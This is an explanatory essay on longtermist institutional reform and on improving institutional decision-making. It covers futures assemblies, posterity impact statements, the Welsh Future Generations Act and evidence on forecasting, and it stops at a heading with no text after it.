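# Longtermist institutional reform and better institutional decision-making as broad ways to improve the long-term future

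## What are broad interventions, and why might they help the far future?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. "Long-term" here means thousands or even millions of years, well beyond the decades politicians usually consider. Longtermists disagree about what to do. Some work on one danger at a time, for example by researching how to keep advanced AI safe or stop an engineered pandemic. Others try to make governments and other powerful institutions more far-sighted, or simply better at making decisions, in the hope that these institutions will cope with whatever dangers come up. Work on institutions is a leading example of a broad intervention, which is an action meant to improve the future through many causal paths.

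Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, break the usual case for longtermism into three claims. First, people in the distant future matter morally, so pure time preference (valuing a benefit less only because it comes later) is a mistake, or should at least be slight. Second, there could be a vast number of these people. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the expected number at 10^14 even if humanity never leaves Earth, which is about 10,000 for every person now alive. Schmidt and Barrett take the exact figures with "a heavy grain of salt", but the argument requires only that future people greatly outnumber present ones. Third, what people do today can sometimes predictably change how the distant future goes. Strong longtermism goes further and makes the long-term future the most important priority, but the case for better institutions depends little on that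 stronger claim.

The claim that we can predictably influence the far future is the hardest of these to defend, since the effects of most actions seem to fade. The counterexample longtermists favour is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad irreversible outcome, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* why effects here need not fade. Such a catastrophe could happen in our own time, nobody could recover from it, and people acting together could prevent it. So working to prevent an event a few years away can affect everything that would come after it.

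Effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can) usually choose among problems by their scale, neglectedness and solvability. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets, which matters because the first people to work on something tend to find the easiest gains. Solvability is how much progress extra effort would bring. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has relied on this test. Its podcast episode *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) discusses the priorities the organisation had reached by then: AI safety, biological risks, nuclear security and the extreme tail of climate change. These are all specific dangers, whereas "better government" is much harder to score because its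 benefits would turn up in many places and nobody can say in advance where most of them will fall.

### Broad and targeted, urgent and patient

The distinction between broad and targeted work goes back to Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which describes a spectrum between the two. Trying to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth is very targeted because it aims at one specific effect. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls somewhere in the middle. Improving education for talented young people is very broad. Its long-run value lies in what Beckstead called ripple effects, benefits that spread from person to person and that nobody can foresee in detail.

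Beckstead argues for broad interventions as a way to produce trajectory changes, which are lasting shifts in the way the world develops. The framers of the US Constitution, for example, could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote still constrains American government, partly because it is so hard to change. Anyone could see that their decision might matter for a long time, but Beckstead thinks it would have been hard to specify in advance which concrete measures to push for. He therefore prefers indirect methods, such as better education, better science and a better political system, when the goal is to make small trajectory changes. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013), which came two months after the thesis, puts the choice in more practical terms, as one between working on specific pivotal challenges and raising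 humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them.

*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), distinguishes the number of causal paths between an action and its goal from the number of steps along each path. Some effective altruists therefore use "broad" and "narrow" for the number of paths, and "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps, since breadth and indirectness are easy to confuse. Promoting peace could lower existential risk along countless long paths. To take an example from near-term health, handing out bed nets saves lives along one path, by keeping mosquitoes off people, in three steps: someone distributes the net, someone hangs it up, and it protects whoever sleeps under it. A plan can also be both narrow and indirect, such as training one lawyer who might, in fifteen years, draft one rule about one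 kind of laboratory.

A plan's chance of failing depends on how many steps each path to success has, how many paths there are, and whether they share any steps. Suppose a path has five steps, each 80% likely to work. The whole path works about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Ten such paths, if they were independent, would give about a 98% chance that at least one works. Political reforms rarely have independent paths, though. A new institution might help with pandemics, wars and climate policy, but all of those benefits depend on one vote in one parliament. If the vote has a 5% chance of going the right way, the chance of getting any of the benefits is at most 5%, however many paths follow from it. A shared step can also turn out to be harmful. If better forecasting mostly helped governments win wars of aggression, for example, the many paths leading from it would spread the damage.

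Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, an earlier version of the 2023 chapter, also distinguish approaches by timing. Urgent approaches aim to set up institutions as soon as possible, to meet dangers that may be close. Patient approaches aim for good institutions in the long run, even if reaching them takes a great deal of time. Either can be broad or targeted. For example, creating a pandemic agency now is urgent and targeted, while appointing an ombudsman for future generations now is urgent and broad. A patient reformer might work towards a blueprint of the ideal state, or might instead try to make institutions better at improving themselves, say by encouraging experiments and learning from the results. Barrett and Schmidt think targeted work looks better the more confident people can be about what would help, and urgent work looks better the more likely it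 is that the present is an unusually decisive time.

Todd argues that the next few decades may be so pivotal, and so open to influence, that it is worth acting now even if nobody knows which events will prove decisive. Koehler and colleagues discuss why it sounds odd to call broad work urgent, since waiting and learning seems the natural response to that uncertainty. One way to act despite it is to work on risk factors, which are conditions that make many catastrophes more likely. Todd's example is war between great powers, since governments at war with each other will struggle to cooperate against other threats.

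### The argument from ignorance

The best-known argument for broad work starts from the claim that people in the past would have done badly at anything else. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and decides to help future people communicate quickly over long distances. This person knows almost nothing about telephones or how anyone might discover them, so drafting designs would waste their time. They would help more by becoming a teacher or fighting political and religious threats to science, and leaving the invention to people who know how to do it.

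Beckstead lists three conditions for the story to work. Future people must want rapid long-distance communication if it is possible at all, they must be vastly better at achieving it than we are, and there must be no very effective way to work on it directly now. He told the story to make a narrower point about infinitely good outcomes. If such outcomes are possible, the best way to pursue them may be to help humanity survive and flourish, and leave the pursuit to more capable descendants. Later writing, including the EA Forum entry, has used the story as a general argument for broad interventions.

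Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, argues for broad interventions by imagining an altruist in 1800, who would have lacked most of modern economics, biology, physics, game theory and the theory of computation. If he had tried to pick the one concrete issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly have been wrong. But he might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that leave everyone better off would still be worth having. Tomasik thinks these may remain among the best options today, and doubts that people now could do much better at picking a specific focus more than a few decades ahead. He grants that anyone who could pick one with decent precision would have high leverage.

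These stories rely on hindsight and leave out the costs. They don't show how much peace or wisdom one person could have brought about in 1800, or whether any of it would have lasted. They also don't settle which broad improvement to promote. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom the EA Forum entry quotes, tells a similar story about someone in England in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and spends a lifetime researching the Devil and the Apocalypse. Branwen concludes that this person should have contributed to economic growth or science. Tomasik's list includes institutions but deliberately leaves out growth and technology, because faster technology may bring dangers forward along with the defences against them. Beckstead, in the slides that Tomasik quotes, grants that broad improvements can strengthen bad things as well as good ones, but argues that faster growth is very likely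 positive. All three start from much the same ignorance but recommend different things.

The most important assumption is that the problem can wait. Leaving a question to wiser successors works only if there are successors, they really are wiser, and they care about roughly the same things as we do. Tomasik worries most about their values, while Ord objects that there may be no successors at all.

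Speaking to Wiblin (2017), in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, Ord dated humanity's power to destroy itself to about seventy years earlier, with the arrival of nuclear weapons, and said that synthetic biology and AI were now adding to it. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he turns this history against the comparison with earlier centuries. Most existential risk today, he argues, comes from technologies that people have developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. Tomasik's altruist had nothing of the kind to aim at, so the failure of targeted work in 1800 is poor evidence about targeted work now. (Ord also argues that broad work already receives far more money.)

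This is a good reply, and it removes the main reason for thinking that targeted work is bound to fail, but it does not show that such work will succeed. Someone can know that a technology is dangerous and still have little idea how to make it safe, in which case Beckstead's condition about the lack of effective direct methods still holds. Some of the dangers are also unknown. By Todd's recollection, Ord ranks an unknown risk as the second or third biggest. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations*, a commentary on the book, points out that Ord gives roughly a 1 in 50 chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years to a group of "other anthropogenic risks", including dystopian scenarios and nanotechnology, but makes no recommendations specific to them. For dangers like these, building competent institutions may be most of what anyone can do to prepare.

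Ord's reply also concerns only existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that this century might lock in values, institutions and distributions of resources that shape civilisation indefinitely. If so, the quality of today's institutions could matter enormously even if humanity survives every danger on Ord's list.

### Why institutions in particular

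A person who accepts all this could still choose to improve schools, science, or public morals. Schmidt and Barrett give reasons for looking at institutions, by which they mostly mean formal ones such as laws and public policies. Their view, which they call institutional longtermism, is that people should often give significant weight to expected long-term effects when evaluating institutions.

The simplest reason to work on institutions is their scale. The US federal budget for 2022 was roughly $6 trillion, and the Chinese Communist Party rules about 1.4 billion people. Governments also have power beyond their budgets, because they make laws and hold a monopoly on force.

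Good institutions also help with nearly any large problem. A state with little corruption, sound ways of gathering knowledge and the ability to organise collective action should handle a pandemic or a diplomatic crisis better than a kleptocracy, whose rulers use the state to extract money for a small elite. This is the part of the case for institutions that most directly addresses our ignorance about the future, because we can improve institutions without knowing which crisis is coming.

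Persistence is more open to dispute. Schmidt and Barrett point to path dependence, the way past decisions constrain later ones. Many former colonies still struggle with dysfunctional institutions that colonisers installed. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe cycles in which inclusive economies produce inclusive politics, which keep the economy inclusive, while in extractive economies a few people capture politics and use it to extract more. Researchers in persistence studies trace present-day outcomes to causes hundreds or thousands of years old, though Schmidt and Barrett also cite critical reviews of that work. Persistence would help reformers preserve a good new institution, but it also makes the bad existing one harder to replace.

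Technology could increase the scale, breadth and persistence of institutions at once. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that AI surveillance and life extension might let dictators hold power for a very long time. MacAskill has raised the possibility that an artificial general intelligence (an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks) could become so powerful that its initial goals stay in force for the long term. In either case, much would depend on which institutions existed when this lock-in happened. These scenarios are speculative, but apart from preventing extinction, lock-in is the clearest explanation Schmidt and Barrett offer of how effects could last indefinitely rather than for centuries.

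They are careful about how far into the future their case extends. "Full" longtermists care about people millions or billions of years from now, while "medium" longtermists care mainly about the next few thousand years. On the full view, institutions matter largely because they might prevent extinction, and that argument depends on disputed assumptions. One is that a future with more happy lives is better, which some philosophers deny. Another is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of extinction will drop to a very low level once humanity gets through the next century or so. If the risk instead stayed at 10% per century forever, surviving this century would give humanity about nine more centuries on average, which is well worth having but far less than a million years.

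The case for broad interventions requires fewer assumptions over medium timescales. An institution that represents future generations, of the kind the philosopher Tyler John and MacAskill have proposed, could make later lives better whether or not it lowers the risk of extinction. Even so, Greaves and Tarsney leave open in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* whether there are many good ways to improve the far future.

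Schmidt and Barrett also say, in a footnote, that they are not telling individual longtermists to prioritise work on institutions over other work. Part of their case is that institutions avoid an awkward feature of longtermism for individuals. Someone who donates to an AI safety organisation may have only a tiny chance of making a huge difference, and many people balk at reasoning that favours a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives over saving a hundred for certain. Institutions typically have a much larger chance of making a difference, so the people who run them seldom need to reason that way. But a campaigner who sets out to change a government may be back in the donor's position, as Barrett and Schmidt acknowledged in the 2022 version. A parliament can redirect billions of dollars, but the campaigner's chance of influencing it may be very small, depending on the reform.

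## What reforms do John and MacAskill propose, and have similar ones worked?

Governments together spend more than $25 trillion a year, but elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), Tyler John and William MacAskill try to explain this political short-termism (governments' tendency to give the future less weight than it deserves) and propose four reforms to reduce it.

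John and MacAskill sort the causes of political short-termism into three groups. Epistemic causes concern what politicians know. When the coronavirus appeared, for example, decision-makers may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS, instead of forecasting from the new virus's own infectiousness and death rate. Motivational causes concern what politicians want. Those who act for friends, family or community will favour people alive today over people who will live in the 23rd century. Institutional causes come from the system politicians work in. Elections, for instance, reward politicians for policies whose benefits voters see soon and whose costs they don't see until later.

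Each kind of cause needs a different remedy. Better forecasts won't help a minister who already knows that a flood barrier will fail in 2060 but would lose the next election by raising taxes to replace it. People disagree about how much each cause matters. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, doubts that elections matter so much, because US presidents in their second term can't run again and don't seem noticeably more far-sighted.

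### The four proposals

John's earlier EA Forum post, *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019), describes 33 institutions and policies, including extra votes for people to cast on behalf of future generations and a fourth branch of government. One, which John credits to Bruce Tonn, is a US "Court of Generations", where the Supreme Court and a citizen from each state would judge whether the country was endangering its descendants. John planned to assess each idea by its long-run value, political feasibility, risk of being taken over by short-term interests, and worth as a symbol for longtermism. In the 2021 paper, he and MacAskill argue that governments could set up research institutes, futures assemblies and posterity impact statements right away. They see the fourth proposal, an upper house for future generations, as a goal for the coming decades or centuries.

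The research institutes would be part of government and would mainly address ignorance about the future. Their staff would track long-term trends, summarise research for legislators, analyse the likely effects of policies and draw attention to problems that fall outside the election cycle. John and MacAskill want the institutes to choose their own topics, and suggest that professional associations, rather than politicians, could pick the researchers. The institutes would only advise, although the law might require legislators to read their reports and respond.

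The main precedent for in-house research is the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 study, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports "useful" to "very useful", and one analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress abolished the OTA anyway. John and MacAskill also cite Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which they think has made the government more receptive to unlikely but catastrophic events. These examples are decent evidence that officials will use such research, but they don't show much about whether Congress made better decisions for the distant future.

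More research also helps only if its conclusions are right. John and MacAskill consider it a bias that people respond more to vivid risks than to abstract social-scientific trends. *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, a critique on the EA Forum, cites the 20th-century overpopulation scare as a counterexample. People who trusted abstract arguments that resources would run out were wrong, and their ideas inspired mass sterilisation and population control programmes in India and China. An official institute that shared their confidence could have made things worse.

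A futures assembly is a permanent body of randomly selected citizens that advises government on behalf of future generations. John and MacAskill suggest 50 to 250 members, who would serve for about two years, earn about as much as a legislator, set their own agenda and consult experts. Its advice would not be binding, but John and MacAskill think a government that ignored it would risk its reputation. Because members never stand for election or raise campaign money, the assembly mainly addresses the institutional causes of short-termism.

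No government had tried this when they wrote, so they rely on evidence from ordinary citizens' assemblies. Ireland's, which began in 2016 with 100 members, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and it substantially shaped the national Climate Action Plan. John adds in *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* that 98% of members of the UK's climate assembly said they had understood almost everything other members said, and 94% felt respected by members who disagreed with them. So randomly chosen citizens can discuss hard questions civilly, and governments sometimes act on their advice. But Irish voters were already debating abortion, and neither case shows that an assembly would defend the interests of people in 2300 against those of people today.

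John cites a Japanese survey by Aoki and Vaithianathan (2012) as evidence on whether telling members to represent future people would be enough. Researchers asked parents to vote on behalf of their children, and a sizeable minority chose a different party from the one they would normally support. John calls this evidence limited. Most parents didn't switch, and parents know and love their children, whereas nobody knows anyone who will be alive in 300 years.

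### Posterity impact statements and the discount rate

Legislators would have to produce a posterity impact statement, a report on a proposed law's long-run effects, for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The statements would address ignorance, because someone would have to study the long-run effects, and incentives, because opponents could use the findings. The penalty for a harmful bill could be just embarrassment, or it could be financial. For example, legislators might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the damage they expect the bill to cause, with any expected benefits to future people offsetting the cost.

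This reform is modelled on environmental impact assessments, which North America, Europe and Australia use, and on the UK's Well-being of Future Generations Bill, which Lord Bird introduced in the House of Lords. The bill, which never became law, would have made public bodies assess how changes in policy or spending would affect future generations at least 25 years ahead, or explain why they didn't need to.

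John and MacAskill want posterity statements to have no cut-off date and to use a zero rate of pure time preference, so that a benefit doesn't count for less just because it comes later. At a rate of even 1% a year, a benefit would have about 37% of its present weight if it came in 100 years and 0.7% if it came in 500, so saving 145 people in 500 years would count for about as much as saving one person now. With a zero rate, an assessor can still give less weight to a benefit that may never arrive. John and MacAskill would ignore an effect centuries away only when there is no reason to think the policy makes it more likely than the alternative does.

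This relies heavily on estimates that nobody alive can check, which makes abuse easier. In *Will MacAskill*, a 2022 episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that groups with no plausible interest in the environment have used environmental reviews to block projects that would have helped it. MacAskill called the prospect of similar abuse "potentially a devastating worry", because future people can't lobby for themselves and others can take over an institution that claims to represent them. Having an independent institute write the statements instead of politicians would make them harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't make a forecast for 2300 any easier to check.

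### An upper house, and pensions that depend on the future

The most radical proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted entirely to future generations. Most members would be citizens chosen at random, with perhaps some experts drawn at random from different fields. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it, so the upper house could block any law it thought harmful to future people. The constitution would limit both houses by protecting the basic rights of present and future people. John and MacAskill cite no precedent, and say the idea would need a culture more focused on the long term than any modern nation has.

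Random selection removes the pressure of elections but doesn't make anyone care about the future, so John and MacAskill add a financial incentive. The house would set measurable long-term targets with help from an independent research institute. The size of its members' pensions would depend on how things had turned out some decades later, which could be determined by whether the house had met its targets or by the judgement of the members then in office.

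If later members do the judging, the incentive can extend well beyond one lifetime. In his later paper, John applies the scheme to a futures assembly with gaps of 30 years. Suppose the 2060 assembly sets the bonuses for the 2030 assembly, and the 2090 assembly sets the bonuses for the 2060 assembly, based partly on how well it judged its predecessor. To earn its own bonuses, the 2060 assembly has to judge the 2030 assembly as people in 2090 would want it to. Members in 2030 therefore have a reason to care about 2090, even if none of them live to see it. In principle, the chain can continue indefinitely.

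The incentives may fail if everyone knows which assembly will be the last. If it is the 2150 assembly, nobody will judge its members, so they have no financial reason to judge fairly. Members in 2120 can foresee this and have less reason to do their job well, which weakens the incentive in 2090, and so on back to the first assembly. John replies that juries work reasonably well without bonuses, and that people in 2150 would probably want to reward those who had helped them and punish those who hadn't. For the incentives to hold, though, members of every earlier assembly would have to be confident of that.

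An assembly that can't tell whether it is the last has more reason to cooperate. In an appendix to the paper, the economist Charlotte Siegmann proves that the scheme can then be a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no assembly could gain by breaking the rules at any stage. The main condition is γ < 1 − δ, where γ is the satisfaction members get from giving a predecessor one pound, as a fraction of what they get from receiving one themselves. The discount δ is the share of a future bonus's value that they lose because they must wait 30 years and might die or see the assembly abolished first. If a promised pound is worth 50p to them today, giving away a pound must bring them less than 50p of satisfaction. Otherwise the bonuses would have to keep growing from one generation to the next, and the promise to pay them would no longer be believable.

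The proof shows that honest judging can last, but so can a corrupt arrangement in which every assembly rewards its predecessor no matter what it did. John expects assemblies to judge honestly because members will want to do the job they were given, and because the public would abolish an obviously corrupt assembly. But the public at the time might be just as keen to abolish an assembly that did its job well by asking them to make sacrifices for people in 2130.

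John acknowledges that nobody has tried anything like this proposal. He thinks it might get policymakers to look a hundred to a thousand years ahead, but is very unlikely to make them plan for the next million years. He hopes that people in both periods will want many of the same things, such as human survival and more knowledge.

### What happened to existing institutions

Israel had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. John and MacAskill think these cases suggest that bodies with a veto or similarly strong powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle, so they recommend starting with advisory ones. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Congress still closed the OTA, which had no formal powers, although it lasted 23 years.

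Wales is the best test of the softer approach. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act, passed in 2015, requires public bodies to work towards seven goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and to balance present needs against long-term ones. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review what they do but can't overrule them. The Act has lasted for more than a decade, which the Israeli and Hungarian offices did not.

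The Act's effects are less impressive. Audit Wales, the public-sector auditor, reported in April 2025 that some public bodies were making different decisions because of the Act, while others had given it "little or no explicit consideration". The Auditor General concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". A committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, took evidence over eight months and reached much the same view in *Fit for the Future?* (Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, 2026). Some witnesses complained of box-ticking, and the Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which organisations use the language of the Act while undermining it. Most of the nearly 350 members of the public who took part knew little about the Act but liked its aims once someone explained them.

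Nobody can say with confidence how much of the change was due to the Act. Several witnesses, including a former commissioner, told the Senedd committee that it is hard to trace a particular decision back to it. Brexit, the pandemic and the rising cost of living also drew attention away from long-term goals. Limited funding may also explain the weak results. The commissioner's office gets about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. An accounting problem also stops it from saving up money for its formal reviews of public bodies, which the committee considered one of the office's most effective tools.

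The committee wants the next Welsh Government to review the Act quickly and to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. In *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (Senedd, 2026), Jenny Rathbone, who chaired the committee, called for "real teeth". This is awkward for John and MacAskill, who recommend weak institutions because strong ones tend not to survive. After ten years with a weak one, Welsh politicians are asking for something stronger. Perhaps this is how a modest reform is meant to lead to a bolder one, but it is too early to tell, since the committee's deadline for the review's draft findings is June 2027.

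Even a complete success in Wales would be limited evidence for longtermism. Most of the Act's goals, including better health and a thriving Welsh language, would also benefit people alive today, and a public body can pursue all of them without considering the distant future.

### Who can speak for people who don't exist yet?

The Welsh commissioner, Derek Walker, takes sides in current political disputes. In October 2026 he urged the Welsh Government not to "take Wales backwards" with its plans for the M4 motorway, as Emily Price reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. His office has also published *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales*. Future people might agree with him, or they might wish that Wales had built more roads and data centres. The *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future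 Generations Wales, 2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050 who thanks today's public for its difficult decisions, although a real ten-year-old in 2050 could disagree with Walker.

Baumann points out that anyone can claim their own agenda is good for future generations, and asks who is to judge. Asking future people wouldn't fully solve the problem, because what we do now affects what they will believe. Suppose a society has to choose between a Red and a Blue ideology, and the winner will last forever. Whichever it chooses, its descendants will hold that ideology and approve of the choice. John's pension scheme has this weakness too, since an assembly could win approval by shaping the values of the people who will judge it. Baumann suggests measuring future people's well-being and freedom of thought as well as their approval.

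Two political theorists defend speaking for future people anyway. *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* (Rose, 2016) argues that we can't leave our descendants entirely free to determine their own lives, because we can't avoid affecting them. On this view, the best we can do is act for them in a spirit of "reflective paternalism". Thompson's *Representing future generations* argues that the present generation should act as a trustee of the democratic process. I think this is the safer idea, because it requires fewer guesses about what future people will want. But a commissioner who followed it would have a much clearer reason to defend fair elections than to oppose a motorway.

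Baumann's other objection is that a society willing to take the future seriously may not need special institutions, while an unwilling one would never agree to them. In a reply on the EA Forum, John says this proves too much, since the same argument would have counted against giving women the vote or banning discrimination. He also cites research suggesting that new laws change what people consider acceptable, so a modest reform could create support for a larger one. Sometimes the will already exists, but incentives discourage action. Baumann answered that he hadn't meant to endorse the objection, at least not in a strong form. John's later paper adds that people regularly vote for rules that demand more of them than they would do voluntarily, such as higher taxes or a ban on eggs from caged hens.

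John's examples show that such reforms can pass. They give less reason to think the reforms will last, because women who had won the vote could use it to defend their gains, which future people will never be able to do. Wales also offers little support for the claim that laws change attitudes, since few people there know about the Act after ten years.

### How the authors' views have changed

John and MacAskill have both become less hopeful. MacAskill told Patel that he was "pessimistic" about longtermist institutions and doubted that the chain of assemblies would work in practice, though he would love a country to try it. For now he prefers narrow reforms that are very good for the long term, with no claim to represent anyone, such as requiring dangerous biology labs to carry liability insurance.

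In *Follow-up on "Institutions for Future Generations"* (2023), John wrote that he had found little strong research on how to build future-oriented institutions and few success stories, and had come to think his project was less valuable than he expected. Giving young people more power, for example, doesn't seem to do much for future generations, and in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* he proposes youth assemblies with delayed rewards instead. The general reforms he still likes are mostly technical, such as lowering the discount rate governments use and bringing more technological expertise into government. He would be excited to see many more economists and political scientists work on the design problems, but he thinks extra resources would do more good in existential risk policy, especially AI policy.

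## Can powerful institutions be made to decide better, and would that do good?

Most of John and MacAskill's reforms are meant to make governments care more about the future, but governments also make bad decisions about things they already care about. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after its intelligence agencies judged it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, although it could as easily have meant 70% or 80%, as 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* points out. The agencies were wrong, and the war cost trillions of dollars and killed thousands of people.

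Effective altruists use the term "improving institutional decision-making" (IIDM) for work on failures like this. It includes attempts to make powerful institutions reason better, choose better aims, or both. In IIDM, "institution" usually means an organisation, such as a ministry, company or foundation, whereas Schmidt and Barrett mostly used the word to mean laws and policies.

### From a career profile to an AI fund

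In 2017 Jess Whittlestone wrote a profile of institutional decision-making for 80,000 Hours, which ranked it among the most pressing problems because better decisions in important institutions could help with almost every other problem. Ian David Moss, a consultant to foundations and government agencies, started a Facebook group for the topic in 2018, which grew to nearly 900 members. But no organisation was coordinating the work, and some effective altruists found the idea too fuzzy to act on. Moss, Clayton and Green therefore announced a volunteer working group, which planned to spend 2021 finding out which institutions matter most and what improves their decisions.

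The working group became the Effective Institutions Project, which monitors important institutions, looks for ways to influence them and advises donors. In a message on Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, written around 2024, the project says that most of its resources go to work on AI. For example, it has connected AI companies with safety researchers and commissioned reports on how bodies such as the US National Security Council could prepare. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, recommended a grant of $400,000 over two years for this work. The Hewlett Foundation gave $350,000 in 2024 for the project's more general work on American government.

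Tyler John now works there as Senior AI Program Officer and manages its Foundation Layer Fund. The fund supports, among other things, research on making AI follow instructions reliably, defences against AI-enabled pandemics, and ways to stop AI from concentrating power. Only some of this resembles the institutional reform John used to write about.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has moved partly in the other direction and is setting up a team to strengthen the institutions that will have to manage the arrival of powerful AI. Watney, who is building the team, worries in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that people imagine powerful AI arriving at a single moment and requiring a single solution, such as a treaty or a technical breakthrough.

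### How the methods work

80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, the current version of Whittlestone's profile, covers forecasting, prediction markets, techniques for group judgement, and changes to how companies and governments work.

Forecasters replace phrases like "highly probable" with numbers that other people can check. A common way to check them is the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, this is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), taken over all their forecasts. Lower is better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and one of 60% scores 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

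Squaring the errors also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. An analyst who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.33 if she says 90% to sound decisive.

Prediction markets derive probabilities from bets. If a contract that pays a dollar when an event happens trades at 30 cents, the price implies a chance of about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Polymarket works this way, while the forecasting site Metaculus relies mainly on reputation and combines its users' forecasts. A market price doesn't come with an explanation, though, and it won't be much use on a topic nobody knows anything about. A market can also give people a reason to bring about the event they have bet on.

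Techniques for group judgement try to stop people from following one another. In an ordinary meeting, the first senior person to speak may decide the group's answer, because each person who agrees makes it harder for the next to object. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, group members answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers as they learn what the others think. Roger Cooke's "classical model" scores experts on how accurate and informative their judgements are, then gives more weight to those who score higher. Other techniques are as simple as listing the assumptions behind a conclusion and checking each one. Researchers have tested few of these techniques against a control group, so it is hard to say which work.

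Governance reforms change who makes decisions and what they gain or lose from them. Unlike better forecasts, these reforms can change an institution's goals. OpenAI, for example, originally put its commercial arm under a nonprofit board so that profit wouldn't take precedence over its mission. Other ideas include new voting systems, faster emergency procedures, and bodies for future generations, which Wales and others have tried.

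### How good forecasts have become

Forecasting has the best evidence of the four, though its first result was disappointing. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the chances of political events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid in South Africa. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. Five teams gave daily probabilities for questions about world politics, and IARPA compared their Brier scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to receive training or work in groups. According to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner, the team beat the combined forecast of a control group by 60% in the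 first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

Tetlock called the best volunteers superforecasters. They tended to combine many kinds of information into an overall guess, while others might rely on one trend or a few studies. The average of their forecasts was usually better than the forecasts of the best individual among them.

AI systems now forecast nearly as well as professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, where zero is a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

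The best individual human forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different test, although its human forecasts date from 2024.

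Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with clear answers that are known fairly soon. 80,000 Hours says it is unproven that anyone can do much better than chance on vaguer questions, or on events more than a few years away. Those are the questions longtermists most want answered. Still, a government that could reliably forecast events six months ahead would be better prepared for a war or a pandemic than one that couldn't.

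### From a forecast to a decision

There is much less evidence that institutions use good forecasts, or that they decide better when they do. 80,000 Hours says it doesn't know much about the extent to which better forecasting improves decisions in practice, especially in large organisations.

An accurate forecast is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose a health ministry learns that there is a 20% chance of a serious pandemic within five years. The forecast must reach someone who believes it, has a budget and a useful option such as stockpiling protective equipment, and follows through. Moss and colleagues list six parts of a good decision: framing it correctly, choosing goals, generating options, gathering information, reasoning soundly and committing to act. Forecasting mainly improves the information and perhaps the reasoning, so a ministry that considers only bad options will still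 choose a bad one.

It also matters why an institution went wrong. If American policymakers misread "highly probable" in 2003, a numerical forecast might have made them hesitate. But some people think the government had already decided to invade and that this shaped the intelligence. If so, it would probably have ignored a better forecast.

The benefit is also hard to measure, because a sensible decision can turn out badly by chance, and governments make few decisions similar enough to compare. A trial that gave forecasts to some offices but not to similar ones would be a start. As AI makes good forecasts easier to get, finding out whether anyone acts on them looks more valuable than making them slightly more accurate.

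### Better at what?

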